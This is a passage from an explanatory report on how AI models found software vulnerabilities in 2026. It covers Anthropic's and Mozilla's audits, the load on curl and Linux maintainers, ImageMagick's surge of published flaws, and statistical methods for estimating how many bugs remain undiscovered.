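The last row is the closest match to April's "fewer than 1%". A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before triage, so some of the 37,966 are certainly false alarms or duplicates. The share of reports that led to a patch is a fairer measure of how maintainers are coping, and it has doubled to about one in eight.

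The first delay comes before maintainers receive a report. Anthropic calls human triage the rate-limiting step, and the outside firms have yet to review more than 31,000 of the candidates. Maintainers had received only 1,862 of the 6,009 bugs that the firms had confirmed through this route. Duplicates account for some of the difference, but Anthropic says that it is also holding back many confirmed bugs because nobody has had time to report them. It sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them, and warns that these may include false alarms.

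Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons why so few reports had led to patches: many were recent, some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it, and the people doing the work were overloaded. The first reason now explains much less. More than five months after May 22, the 629 known patches would cover only 39% of the reports sent by that date, even if every patch were for one of those reports. Unannounced fixes and duplicate reports make the true share higher by an unknown amount. Anthropic found so many duplicates among its reports that three of its totals fell between October and November.

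Sergei G's much smaller audit had a better rate, with 33 of 71 reports resolved. Companies that scan their own code can be faster still. Users of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for enterprise customers, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic says this is largely because the companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and on coordination with an outsider.

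For months outsiders could check little of this. In June VulnCheck, a security company, pointed out that the public list of fixed findings had stayed at 27 for nearly three weeks. Anthropic does publish a *hash* of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code computed from the finding's details. It doesn't reveal them, but anyone can use it later to verify that they haven't changed. By November the list had 7,349 entries, and the findings had received 733 identifiers in public catalogues of vulnerabilities.

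### The people who receive the reports

Until early 2026, maintainers mostly complained that AI-generated reports were wrong. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that anyone can cheaply ask a model to find a "problem" in some code, but the project has to spend much more time and money establishing that it isn't one. Rewards for reporting vulnerabilities, known as *bug bounties*, gave people a reason to submit doubtful reports in the hope of being paid. curl stopped paying them at the end of January 2026. According to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*, similar worries led the Internet Bug Bounty, a programme run through the reporting platform HackerOne, to close or restrict its rewards.

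Curl also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, but soon regretted it. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) lists fifteen shortcomings of reporting through GitHub. For example, GitHub emailed the full text of confidential reports and gave the project no way to publish invalid reports marked as invalid. On March 1 curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards. The number of reports had dropped sharply by then, though Stenberg wasn't sure whether this was because rewards had ended or because people had not found the new address.

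The relief ended around March, when the reports came back in greater numbers, and this time they were mostly right. Stenberg (2026) writes in *The pressure* that by late May curl was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. For each report, he had to verify the claim, judge how much it mattered, write a patch, work out when the bug had entered the code, write a public advisory and discuss it all with the reporter and the rest of the team. He was spending almost all his days on this work, and his wife raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

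Accurate reports take more work than bad ones, because a maintainer can close a bad one once its error is clear. Stenberg rejects the advice to ignore reports that involved AI, because the vulnerabilities are real and ignoring them would leave users exposed. He can't dismiss the minor ones either, because if curl refuses to give a genuine vulnerability a CVE number, the reporter can appeal and another organization will assign one.

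The Linux kernel's security team has had much the same experience. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, one of the developers who handle its reports, as saying that the team received two or three a week about two years earlier, perhaps ten a week in 2025, and five to ten a day by April 2026. Most reports were now correct, and the team had brought in more maintainers. It had also begun to receive reports of the same bug from different people every day.

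When many people run similar models on the same public code, they naturally send in duplicate reports. According to the kernel's new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's article *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers often find the same bug on the same day. The kernel's security list is private, so they can't see each other's reports. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". Tom's Hardware reports that maintainers were spending their time pointing people to fixes from weeks earlier. Torvalds asked people who report bugs to write a patch as well, so that they would add something to the AI's work.

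The curl project accepted no vulnerability reports in July to give its maintainers a rest. They took holidays and reviewed long-neglected features. In *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, Stenberg (2026) calls the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He knew of no attack resulting from it, though he admitted that it was too early to be sure. The October release then had to fix 22 vulnerabilities, including curl's first high-severity one in three years, which led the team to bring the release forward by a few weeks.

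Since October 26, curl has handled all reports of low and medium severity in public, so anyone can see what others have reported and help assess or fix it. Attackers can also read about these bugs before a release fixes them. Stenberg accepts that risk only for flaws below high severity, and describes the change as a way for the project to survive.

### Writing the fix

Models can draft patches too. Ben Asher and colleagues recommend that an agent check that the original input no longer triggers the bug after its patch and that the project's tests still pass. They warn that a patch can pass both checks and still not be good enough to accept. For example, it might block the one input in the report but leave the underlying mistake reachable in another way. They advise maintainers to review the patch as closely as one from any other outsider.

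In curl's batch of 45 reports, a few of the suggested patches were almost exactly what the maintainers needed, but more often someone had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still waiting to be fixed when Stenberg described the batch. A hasty fix can create more work later, because researchers now run their models on every fix curl announces, looking for similar mistakes and anything the fix missed.

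Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had helped to find in a single version of Firefox, and Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* reports that over 100 people contributed code to the effort. Few C libraries have nearly that many developers. Anthropic said in May that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and that some open-source maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

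Money can help, depending on what it buys. TNW (2026) reports that Anthropic's $35 million fund will support patching live vulnerabilities and automating scanning and patching. The fund's model credits can pay for more draft patches but not for more hours to read them. Stenberg asked companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts so that the project could pay more developers. None signed up during the July pause, when only paying customers could count on help.

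### From the patch to the user's computer

A released patch protects the people who install it but increases the risk for those who don't. In an open-source project, anyone can see which lines a security fix changed and use them to find the flaw, which remains on every computer running the old version. Researchers call a vulnerability in this state an *N-day*, after the number of days since it became public.

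Defenders used to have some time after a patch came out, because few people had the skills to work out an attack from it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 patched vulnerabilities. In the paper's own tests on recent Firefox and Windows patches, models sometimes needed only hours.

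Installation is slower than that even under good conditions. Firefox updates itself, but the fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied took a median of 19 days to get from Mozilla's public code to users in a release. Mozilla has since started releasing its small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. Microsoft's managed update service for Windows typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's computers, and forces a restart only on day 11. Medical devices and industrial control systems can take far longer, because their owners may be able to update them only at fixed times.

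The industry's usual disclosure rule is meant to allow for this delay. A researcher keeps a vulnerability's details private for 90 days or, if a patch comes sooner, for about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. But the patch is visible even while the researcher withholds the description, and the rule works only if everyone who has to prepare an update hears about the vulnerability in time.

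In April 2026, the Linux kernel's developers published a brief record of the fix for a flaw called Copy Fail, among a hundred other records. A week later, a security company released a working demonstration of how any user with an account could use the flaw to take over a machine. Red Hat and the other companies and projects that package Linux for users learned of the flaw only that day, along with the public. Red Hat delivered its first update five days later.

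Red Hat's customers then had to install the fix, and they opened more than 1,300 support cases about the flaw. Some relied on old applications that tend to break when the operating system changes, while others had to negotiate with colleagues who wanted no downtime. Red Hat argues that installing every patch is no longer workable, and that organizations should decide which flaws threaten them and limit the damage from the others. It sells advice on doing so, but its own workload supports the argument. Red Hat triaged 7,722 vulnerabilities in 2025, and in the first half of May 2026 it was triaging them at a rate of more than 17,000 a year.

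Bugs in libraries are also a problem for the other programs that contain copies of them. Sergei G found bugs in packages two or three layers below the application that a person uses. A fix helps that person only after the maintainers of every package in between release a new version and the application's developers adopt it. The same applies to the outside libraries that ImageMagick uses to read common image formats.

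Sometimes nobody knows who should make the update. A large American power company asked Stenberg to replace an old copy of curl's library that its security scanner had found on a Windows computer. Thousands of Windows programs install their own copies of the library, built in different ways, and the wrong replacement would probably crash the program that uses it. He told the company to find out which program was using the file, because only the people who had built that copy could safely update it.

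## What audits found in ImageMagick

The number of vulnerabilities published in ImageMagick rose more than tenfold in 2026. stack.watch's *ImageMagick* page, which tracks the CVE catalogue, shows 253 up to November 18, compared with 22 in all of 2025.

| Year | Published vulnerabilities | Average severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 60 | 7.24 |
| 2019 | 64 | 7.06 |
| 2020 | 40 | 4.54 |
| 2021 | 16 | 4.70 |
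| 2022 | 15 | 6.54 |
| 2023 | 16 | 6.11 |
| 2024 | 3 | 7.65 |
| 2025 | 22 | 5.62 |
| 2026, to November 18 | 253 | 5.38 |

### Checking the count

A jump this large could partly reflect double counting or a change in what people report. The developers of Debian, a free operating system based on Linux, keep their own list of flaws in the copy of ImageMagick they distribute. That list, *Information on source package imagemagick*, also has 22 CVE numbers for 2025. For 2026 it had 149 by September 3, which leaves about a hundred for the next eleven weeks. That fits OpenNET's *Атаки на приложения, использующие ImageMagick в конфигурации по умолчанию* (2026), a Russian news report of November 13 that the project had fixed about a hundred vulnerabilities in two months.

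One flaw can still end up with two entries. The Julia programming language's security database has two entries for runaway recursion in the same function of *ImageMagick_jll*, the version of ImageMagick that Julia users install. These may be separate mistakes or the same one. Even if thirty of the 253 were duplicates, the increase would still be tenfold.

Reporting habits changed during the year. In June the security company VulnCheck began giving CVE numbers to flaws that ImageMagick's developers had already fixed. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-56368* (2026) describes one of them, a memory leak whose number VulnCheck published on June 24. The fix was in version 7.1.2-15, released before March 9. Another leak, in the code for a format called ASHLAR, probably went almost four months without a number. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026032534* (2026) listed such a leak without a number on March 25, and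 according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-56375* (2026), VulnCheck published one on July 15. Eighteen of Debian's 149 numbers come from the same narrow range as these two. By October the delay was shorter. A GCVE record (2026) describes a leak that became public on September 27 and got its number about two weeks later.

Assigning CVE numbers to older flaws that lacked them makes 2026 look somewhat worse than years in which nobody did this, but these eighteen entries account for little of the increase of 231. Minor flaws also received CVE numbers in earlier years. Freexian, which maintains old Debian releases, lists several ImageMagick memory leaks with CVE numbers from 2017 and 2018.

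The increase was already under way by the end of February, when ImageMagick's updates fixed 40 vulnerabilities. A German government notice of March 9, BSI's *ImageMagick* (2026), listed another 17. By mid-June the year's total was probably around 100. This estimate comes from comparing two databases. CVEFeed's *IMAGEMAGICK* had 664 entries for all years in December 2025, and cve.yack.one's *Imagemagick* had 767 in June. The total is still rising. On December 1, Debian's status page for the package, *imagemagick*, listed 49 open security issues in the current stable release, 30 of which had no CVE number yet.

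ImageMagick had an earlier surge of reported vulnerabilities, before language models could audit C code. The table above starts in 2018, but cve.yack.one has about 180 entries from roughly three months in early 2017, a faster pace than in the autumn of 2026. By 2024 the annual count had fallen to three. The discoveries of 2026 suggest that people had mostly stopped finding the vulnerabilities that remained, so the low count was poor evidence that the code was nearly clean.

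### Which findings came from AI

Public records attribute few of these vulnerabilities to AI. The earliest case is from August 2025. Ground News' *ImageMagick Vulnerabilities Cause Memory Corruption and Integer Overflows* attributes four to Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding vulnerabilities. Cyber Security News' *Multiple ImageMagick Vulnerabilities Cause Memory Corruption and Integer Overflows* attributes what seem to be the same four to a researcher called "urban-warrior". That may only be the account that published the advisories, and neither article is strong evidence.

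Anthropic's record of a Mythos Preview finding is much clearer. The model found a buffer overflow in the code that reads MVG, ImageMagick's own format for vector drawings. The code copied text into a buffer without checking that it would fit. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-T44WA684 · ImageMagick* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 29 | The finding enters Anthropic's tracker |
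| April 5 | The security firm Trail of Bits, having confirmed the bug, reports it, and the maintainer acknowledges the report the same day |
| April 14 | ImageMagick's developers release a patch |
| May 20 | Anthropic makes the finding public |

The model, Trail of Bits and the maintainer all rated the flaw high severity. Triage took a week, and the patch took nine days, a little faster than the two-week average Anthropic reported for serious Mythos findings. Users then had 36 days to update before Anthropic published the details. Outsiders can check the record against a hash Anthropic published on April 5.

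Octagon Networks, a security firm, used an AI tool called pwn.ai and found ways around ImageMagick's *security policy*, a settings file in which an administrator specifies what the program may read, write and run, and how much memory it may use. On some systems, an attacker could use them to run code. According to Heise's *AI finds critical ImageMagick vulnerabilities in default configurations*, the tool started with a web application for processing invoices and identified ImageMagick as the program that handled uploaded files. It then installed its own copy of ImageMagick in an isolated environment and studied it.

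Octagon wrote that millions of servers were vulnerable. *ImageMagick zero-days bypass multiple security policies* (2026), by another security company, Hadrian, is more careful about the consequences and points out that on default installations an attacker could write files only to the temporary directory. ImageMagick's developers adjusted a policy and replied that the default policies were only a starting point for administrators. Octagon also complained that the developers had fixed one affected component without a CVE number or a security notice, and that the fix had not reached Ubuntu 22.04, a widely used version of Linux. At least one AI finding is therefore missing from the count of 253.

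For most of the other vulnerabilities, nobody outside the project can tell whether a model was involved. In the March CVE records covered by BSI's notice, the field for how the flaw was discovered reads "UNKNOWN". Ubuntu's *USN-8592-1* (2026) names Hao Ren as the discoverer of one flaw, names nobody for another, and does not mention tools. VulnCheck's record of the ASHLAR leak credits a pseudonym, and one of the advisories collected by GitLab credits a conventional fuzzer, AFL++. Such credits don't rule out a model, because the person named may have used one, or a model may have used the fuzzer.

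The timing suggests that AI caused much of the increase, since curl and the Linux kernel received far more valid reports in the same months. But Mythos Preview cannot have started the increase, because ImageMagick had published more than fifty vulnerabilities that year before Anthropic logged the MVG finding on March 29.

### What kinds of flaws they were

Two lists together cover about four-fifths of the year's vulnerabilities. Julia's database has 150 entries from January to August, 135 with titles that show what went wrong. The 50 newest entries at stack.watch run from October 12 to November 18. Based on their titles and descriptions, the 185 usable entries break down as follows.

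| Kind of flaw | January to August | October and November | Both | Share | High or critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 75 | 20 | 95 | 51% | 26 |
| Memory leaks | 22 | 11 | 33 | 18% | 3 |
| Resource exhaustion | 18 | 10 | 28 | 15% | 8 |
| Policy, injection and other | 14 | 7 | 21 | 11% | 4 |
| Null pointers and division by zero | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4% | 4 |
| Total | 135 | 50 | 185 | | 45 |

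Most of the memory errors are reads or writes past the end of a buffer. Others are uses of freed memory, or cases where ImageMagick returned memory it never filled in, which may hold data from someone else's picture. A *memory leak* is memory that the program forgets to free. One leak is harmless, but a server that processes millions of pictures can gradually run out of memory. *Resource exhaustion* covers endless loops, runaway recursion and images that get past the limits on memory or size. *Injection* means that an attacker's text ends up in ImageMagick's output, or in a command, where another program treats it as instructions. A *null pointer* is an address that points to nothing, and a program that uses one normally crashes.

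Some entries could reasonably go in another row. For example, several policy bypasses appear under resource exhaustion because an attacker could use them only to consume memory or processing time.

The list is long partly because ImageMagick supports many formats, and developers have to remember the same precautions in the code for each one. For example, the policy can limit how many images ImageMagick reads from a single file, but the code for MNG and PSD files did not enforce that limit properly, and in October the same problem turned up for PostScript, PDF and XPS. Many of the leaks occur when an operation fails, often because memory has run out, and the function returns early without freeing the memory it had already reserved.

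The developers did not always repair the faulty code. They removed the feature for writing files in MSL, ImageMagick's scripting language, because it had a use-after-free and was not officially supported. For a weakness in image encryption, they clarified the documentation. They redesigned a service that shares image data between computers because, according to the advisory, it was "originally designed to operate without a challenge–response authentication model".

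The severity ratings are harder to interpret than the types. In Julia's list, 46 of the 150 entries (31%) are rated high or critical. Among the 50 from the autumn, only two are high and none is critical. This may mean that people found the worst flaws first, but the scoring also changed. VulnCheck uses a newer version of CVSS, the standard formula for rating vulnerabilities, which can give very different scores from the old one. For one memory leak, the security company Intruder displays a score of 2.1 from VulnCheck under the new version and 7.5 under the old one.

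Even scores within one list can be hard to reconcile. Julia's two entries for runaway recursion in the same function have scores of 5.5 and 9.8. A buffer overflow that occurs only on 32-bit systems, which few servers still use, also has a score of 9.8.

Scores are also a poor guide to which flaws attackers use. According to stack.watch, CISA lists three ImageMagick vulnerabilities as known to have been exploited. All three date from 2016, and none is a memory error. One let attackers run commands, one let them delete files, and one let them make the server send requests to other systems.

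In November 2026, CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, warned of a similar weakness that could let attackers read and write files through applications using ImageMagick with its default settings. OpenNET reports that researchers had confirmed the problem in applications based on WordPress and Ruby on Rails, two common foundations for websites. The problem came from settings that let ImageMagick pass certain files to external programs, so an audit that looks only for memory errors would miss it.

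### How many a Rust version would have avoided

Of the 185 vulnerabilities, 95 (51%) are memory errors. If ImageMagick had been written in Rust without unsafe code, none of these could have corrupted memory or exposed its contents. Including Julia's 15 untitled entries would put the share between 48% (95 of 200), if none of them were memory errors, and 55% (110 of 200), if all of them were.

Rust would probably have prevented most of the 33 leaks as well. It does not guarantee that programs never leak, but ownership frees memory even when a function returns early after an error, which is the case ImageMagick's developers kept missing in C. Adding the leaks brings the share to 128 out of 185, or 69%. Some leaks would be exceptions, such as those in PerlMagick, ImageMagick's Perl interface.

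The remaining 57, or 31%, would need the same care in Rust as in C. Rust does not prevent endless loops or forgotten policy checks. Safe Rust has no null pointers, but a program will still stop if it tries to use a missing value as if it were present, or divides by zero.

Rust would probably have prevented a smaller share of the security reports than the half or two-thirds these percentages suggest. At least 16 of the 95 memory errors involve using or freeing memory that the program had already freed, and Rust's compiler would have rejected that code. Most of the others are out-of-bounds accesses, which Rust's bounds checks would turn into crashes unless the programmer handled the bad value, and somebody might still report such a crash as a vulnerability. The flaws most likely to have disappeared completely are those 16 errors and the 33 leaks, about a quarter of the total.

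The estimate covers only ImageMagick's own code. *HEIF Heist*, by the security company Hacktron, describes attacks through libheif and libde265, C and C++ libraries that decode HEIF and related image formats and are often installed on servers along with ImageMagick or similar programs. Hacktron lists OpenAI, Slack and Meta among the companies whose systems it could have broken into. A Rust version of ImageMagick that still called these libraries would have been open to the same attacks.

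### Fixes that needed another fix

At least five of the year's advisories exist because an earlier fix was incomplete or wrong. In March, ImageMagick's developers fixed a buffer overflow in the code that writes MNG, a format for animated images, but the overflow could still occur if the file contained several frames. Ben Asher and colleagues warned about this kind of partial patch. Another fix introduced a bug that could make the program write one byte past the end of a buffer.

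The other three involved policies or injection. Julia's *JLSEC-2026-947* describes a flaw that let a malicious file insert code into the PostScript and HTML documents that ImageMagick produced. The patch in version 7.1.2-15 did not fully protect the HTML output. Mageia, another Linux distribution, sent its users the further fix on July 14, according to *MGASA-2026-0252* (2026). The remaining two advisories followed incomplete fixes for ways around the security policy, and the later one appeared in October.

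Five out of more than 250 is a small share, but the count includes only cases in which the new advisory mentions the old fix. Policy and injection flaws account for three of the five but only about a tenth of the sample. This could be chance, or it may be because policy fixes are harder to test. A developer can check the fix for a memory error by rerunning the original input with a sanitizer, but a policy has to hold for every way of naming a file and every route through which ImageMagick might open it.

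Distributors of ImageMagick can also introduce mistakes. Debian's older releases contain older versions of the program, so its volunteers have to adapt each fix to code that may differ from the current version. On April 12, Debian released an update for one of these older versions to repair something its earlier fix for another of the year's vulnerabilities had broken.

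## Why a search for vulnerabilities has no natural end

Running ImageMagick on one input with a sanitizer can prove that it has a buffer overflow, but no test of this kind can prove that none remain. The low number of vulnerabilities published in 2024 was not proof either, as the discoveries of 2026 showed.

Runs that find nothing are weak evidence that no bugs remain, because the remaining bugs may be ones that few runs find. Suppose that one run in a thousand would find a certain bug. The chance that a thousand runs all miss it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Ten thousand runs would almost certainly find it, but they would have a 90% chance of missing a bug that only one run in 100,000 finds.

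Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, contrasts this with formal verification, in which a tool proves that a program is free of some kind of error for every possible input. Verification has a natural end, but the halting problem implies that no tool can do it for all programs. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) examines what that limit means for finding vulnerabilities in practice. For most old C code, people have to search and decide when to stop, which Böhme calls "mostly a judgement call".

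### Estimating what remains

Böhme used methods from ecology to quantify that judgement. Ecologists who catch insects in a rainforest estimate how many species they have not yet caught. One method they use is the *Good-Turing rule*, which Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War. For an audit, the rule estimates the chance that the next finding is a new bug as *f*₁/*n*, where *n* is the number of findings so far, including repeats, and *f*₁ is the number of bugs found exactly once.

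Suppose that repeated runs over a C library have produced 100 findings, distributed as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Times each bug turned up | Bugs | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 61 | 100 |

The chance that the next finding is new is then about 40/100, or 0.4. Comparing each of the 100 findings with the other 99 shows that 40 are bugs the others don't include, so the next finding should be new about as often.

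If each finding has probability *p*ᵢ of being bug *i*, the expected number of bugs seen exactly once in *n* findings is the sum of *n* *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all bugs. Dividing by *n* gives the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the probability that the *n*th finding is a bug not found before.

The 0.4 is the chance that the next finding, rather than the next run, is a new bug. If only one run in ten finds anything, the chance that the next run produces a new bug is 0.04. The rule also doesn't give the number of bugs left. Even if the chance that the next finding is new were only 1%, a thousand undiscovered bugs could remain, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being that finding. The statistician Anne Chao devised a formula for a rough minimum number of bugs left, *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₂ is the number of bugs seen exactly twice. In the example that is 1,600/30, which gives a rough minimum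 of 53 bugs beyond the 61 already found.

Both formulas assume that every finding is a random draw with the same chances as the last. Fuzzers violate this assumption because they use the results of earlier inputs to choose the next ones. Böhme still found his estimators reasonably accurate when he tested them on six programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, and they improved as the fuzzer ran longer. Audits by language models can violate the assumption more seriously. Carlini and colleagues gave each agent a different file, which removes the repeat findings that the rule depends on. With one agent per file, nearly every bug turns up only once, so the estimate stays close to 1 however clean the code is.

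The person counting also has to recognize duplicates and remove false alarms. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), language models scanned small JavaScript programs five times under identical conditions. Of the 158 findings that matched those of a conventional scanner, 134 appeared in all five runs. Another 161 findings did not match any the scanner reported, and 80 of those appeared only once. The rule gives about 0.23 for the unmatched findings and at most 0.035 for the matched ones. Some of the unmatched findings may be real bugs, but if most are mistakes, an auditor who counts them will conclude that many bugs remain undiscovered when the model is mostly producing new errors.

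The most important limit is that the rule covers only bugs that the searcher in use can find. A bug that a fuzzer can never trigger has zero probability of being found by it and adds nothing to the estimate, so the estimate can fall almost to zero while the code still contains bugs that another method would find on its first day.

### The rising cost of each new bug

Even with the same tool, later bugs take far more computing power to find than early ones. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost three hundred open-source programs. They found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same bugs again. But in a fixed time, each doubling adds only about as many new bugs as the previous one, so finding linearly more bugs takes exponentially more machines.

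They illustrate this with an imaginary case in which Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines until it finds nothing new for a month. It then uses a hundred times as many machines, 2.5 million, and finds five more critical bugs in a month. After Google fixes those, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find another five in a month.

The explanation starts from a formula for the expected number of distinct bugs after *n* random inputs:

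*S*(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ]

Each term is the chance that bug *i* has turned up at least once. A bug becomes likely to appear when *n* reaches about 1/*p*ᵢ. Suppose the easiest bug turns up once in a hundred inputs, and each of the others is half as likely as the one before. The fuzzer will probably need about 100 inputs to find the first bug, 200 for the second, 400 for the third and more than 50,000 for the tenth. The probabilities of real bugs don't halve so regularly, but the result is similar if they are spread over many orders of magnitude.

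Böhme and Falk simulated the millions of machines by compressing the timestamps of recorded fuzzing runs, as if a faster fuzzer had generated the same inputs. They assumed that the machines could share their work without overhead, so real costs would be higher. Their direct evidence on vulnerabilities comes from 25 programs with one known vulnerability each, so the curve is based on only a few discoveries. The evidence on *coverage*, the amount of code that the fuzzer runs, is much larger and mostly fits the same pattern. For some programs the returns were even worse. In 45 minutes, 64 machines covered no more of the network tool Wireshark than eight did. In libxml2, a library that reads XML files, coverage unexpectedly picked up again late in the search, so a flattening curve does not prove that a fuzzer is nearly finished.

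This result partly favors defenders. Whoever searches first with a given tool finds the easy bugs, so an attacker who later uses the same tool needs exponentially more effort to find new ones. The advantage disappears if the attacker has a better tool.

### Repeated runs of a language model

A language model that searches the same code repeatedly under the same instructions should also run into diminishing returns, because *S*(*n*) applies to any searcher whose runs are independent and have fixed chances of success. Published data show that single runs miss a lot. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), each model audited the same code twice, and between 35% and 83% of a model's confirmed vulnerabilities turned up in both runs. If the two runs found equal numbers, about half of the second run's findings were new at 35% overlap and about a tenth at 83%.

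Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), who work at AISLE, ran more repetitions in *HoF-Bench*. They built the test from 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE's own system had found in eight projects, including OpenSSL and curl. Ten small, cheap models each searched for every vulnerability four times, with the relevant files already picked out. On average, a single pass found 68% of the vulnerabilities that the same model found in four passes. The three further passes added about 12 to 20 vulnerabilities per model.

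Those figures show diminishing returns, but not that the cost rises exponentially. Going from one pass to four is only two doublings, too few to tell a curve that keeps climbing slowly from one that levels off. The number of bugs found must level off eventually in any case, because the test contains only 95 known bugs. Nobody appears to have published the experiment that would settle the question, which is to run one model on the same large C program hundreds or thousands of times and record which bugs each run finds.

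Running different models found slightly more vulnerabilities than running the same model repeatedly. Four passes by the best single model found 65 of the 95 vulnerabilities, while one pass by each of the four leading models found 68 on average. The weaker models contributed to this improvement because they missed different bugs. All the models together, over forty passes with some background on the code, found 84. Nine of the 11 they all missed were in C, although fewer than half of the vulnerabilities in the test were in C. The median model found 81% of the JavaScript vulnerabilities in four passes and only 31% of those in C. So, at least with models of this size, when a search stops finding new vulnerabilities, an auditor has the least reason to think none remain if the code is old C.

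### Whether fixing bugs uses up the supply

Security researchers were arguing about this long before language models. In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether the work did any good. Publishing a vulnerability leads to attacks on people who have not installed the fix, at a cost Rescorla calls *C*pub. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the same bug independently. If that happens, with probability *p*ᵣ, there is a period of secret attacks costing *C*priv, followed by the public ones. Publishing therefore reduces the expected damage only if

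*p*ᵣ(*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub

If a program has so many bugs that fixing some barely reduces the number left, two people will rarely find the same one. Then *p*ᵣ is close to zero and publishing a bug does more harm than good.

To see whether the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities was shrinking, Rescorla took a public catalogue of vulnerabilities and estimated when each one had entered the code. In four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, the rate of discovery did not clearly decline as the software aged. When Rescorla grouped the vulnerabilities by the year they entered the code, the rate clearly declined for only one year out of four. Even under assumptions that exaggerated depletion, people took about two and a half years to find half of the vulnerabilities, and Rescorla could not rule out zero depletion. Rescorla admits that the data were poor. The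 catalogue often had the wrong starting version for a bug, and nobody knew how hard people had been looking.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), used better data and reached a different answer. They studied OpenBSD, whose public archive records every change to the code, so they could trace each vulnerability to the version that introduced it. They looked only at vulnerabilities already present in the May 1998 version. People reported 58 of these in the first half of the seven-and-a-half-year study and 28 in the second. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate that the expected rate of reports fell from one every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end, and that people had found about two-thirds of the old vulnerabilities.

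So the supply of vulnerabilities did shrink, but slowly. Half of the old vulnerabilities that people eventually reported went unreported for more than 2.6 years. Ozment had predicted a faster decline in an earlier paper, which used data on bugs found by more than one person to argue against Rescorla. *Milk or Wine* cannot distinguish a shortage of bugs from a loss of interest in looking for them. Only one of the seven statistical models the researchers tried fitted the data acceptably.

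Later studies differ mainly in what they count. Shi, Zou and colleagues' *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and found that both became more secure with age. Google has reported a similar decline in vulnerabilities in Android's older code. *Software Security Economics* counted all the vulnerabilities fixed in Mozilla's software and two Apache web servers, whatever the age of the code, and found no decline. The two results are compatible if developers add new bugs about as fast as others remove old ones. In OpenBSD, 53 of the 140 vulnerabilities reported during the original study came from code added later.

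The discoveries of 2026 weaken the case for depletion. The OpenBSD bug that Mythos Preview found had been in the code since 1998, so it survived nearly all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied and another two decades. One such bug is consistent with their estimate that about a third of the old vulnerabilities were still undiscovered. But *SoK* (2026), a review of a decade of public records, found that reports of severe bugs at least ten years old in widely used code became several times more frequent in 2026. The earlier decline in reports showed that people were running out of bugs they could find with their existing methods, but other bugs remained.

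Rescorla's argument against publishing holds up less well today than the doubts about depletion. If *p*ᵣ is 0.1, publishing is worthwhile only if the secret attacks would do more than nine times the damage of the public ones, but that threshold falls to about one ninth if *p*ᵣ is 0.9. Linux developers now see several researchers report the same bug on the same day, and attackers can use similar models, so *p*ᵣ is probably much higher than it was in 2004 for bugs those models can find.

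### Mozilla's case that the bugs will run out

Mozilla has made the strongest recent claim that a search can end. In April 2026, it released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found through its work with Mythos Preview, and declared in *The zero-days are numbered* that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could finally find them all. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* attributes the claim to Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer.

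Mozilla had built its own system on top of its existing fuzzing infrastructure. Like Anthropic's, it gave each agent a single file to search. The engineers first used the older Opus 4.6, mainly to look for ways out of the *sandbox*, the barrier that confines a web page's code if an attacker takes it over. Fuzzers are bad at finding such escapes. Once the system worked, the engineers could easily switch to Mythos Preview.

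Of the 271 vulnerabilities, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It assigns a high rating when a sanitizer reports certain kinds of memory error, without checking whether an exploit is possible. A single high-severity bug is usually not enough to take over Firefox. The vulnerabilities included one that was 15 years old and one that was 20. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Going by Mozilla's breakdown, the AI system found about four-fifths of the 423.

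Mozilla argues that attackers lose their advantage if a model can find every bug that an expert can. They have had that advantage because they need only one bug, and can spend months of expert work finding one that automated tools miss. Mozilla also argues that Firefox does not contain an endless supply of stranger bugs that experts could not find, because people designed it in modules so that they could reason about whether it was correct. Mozilla had seen no bug from the model that an elite human researcher could not have found.

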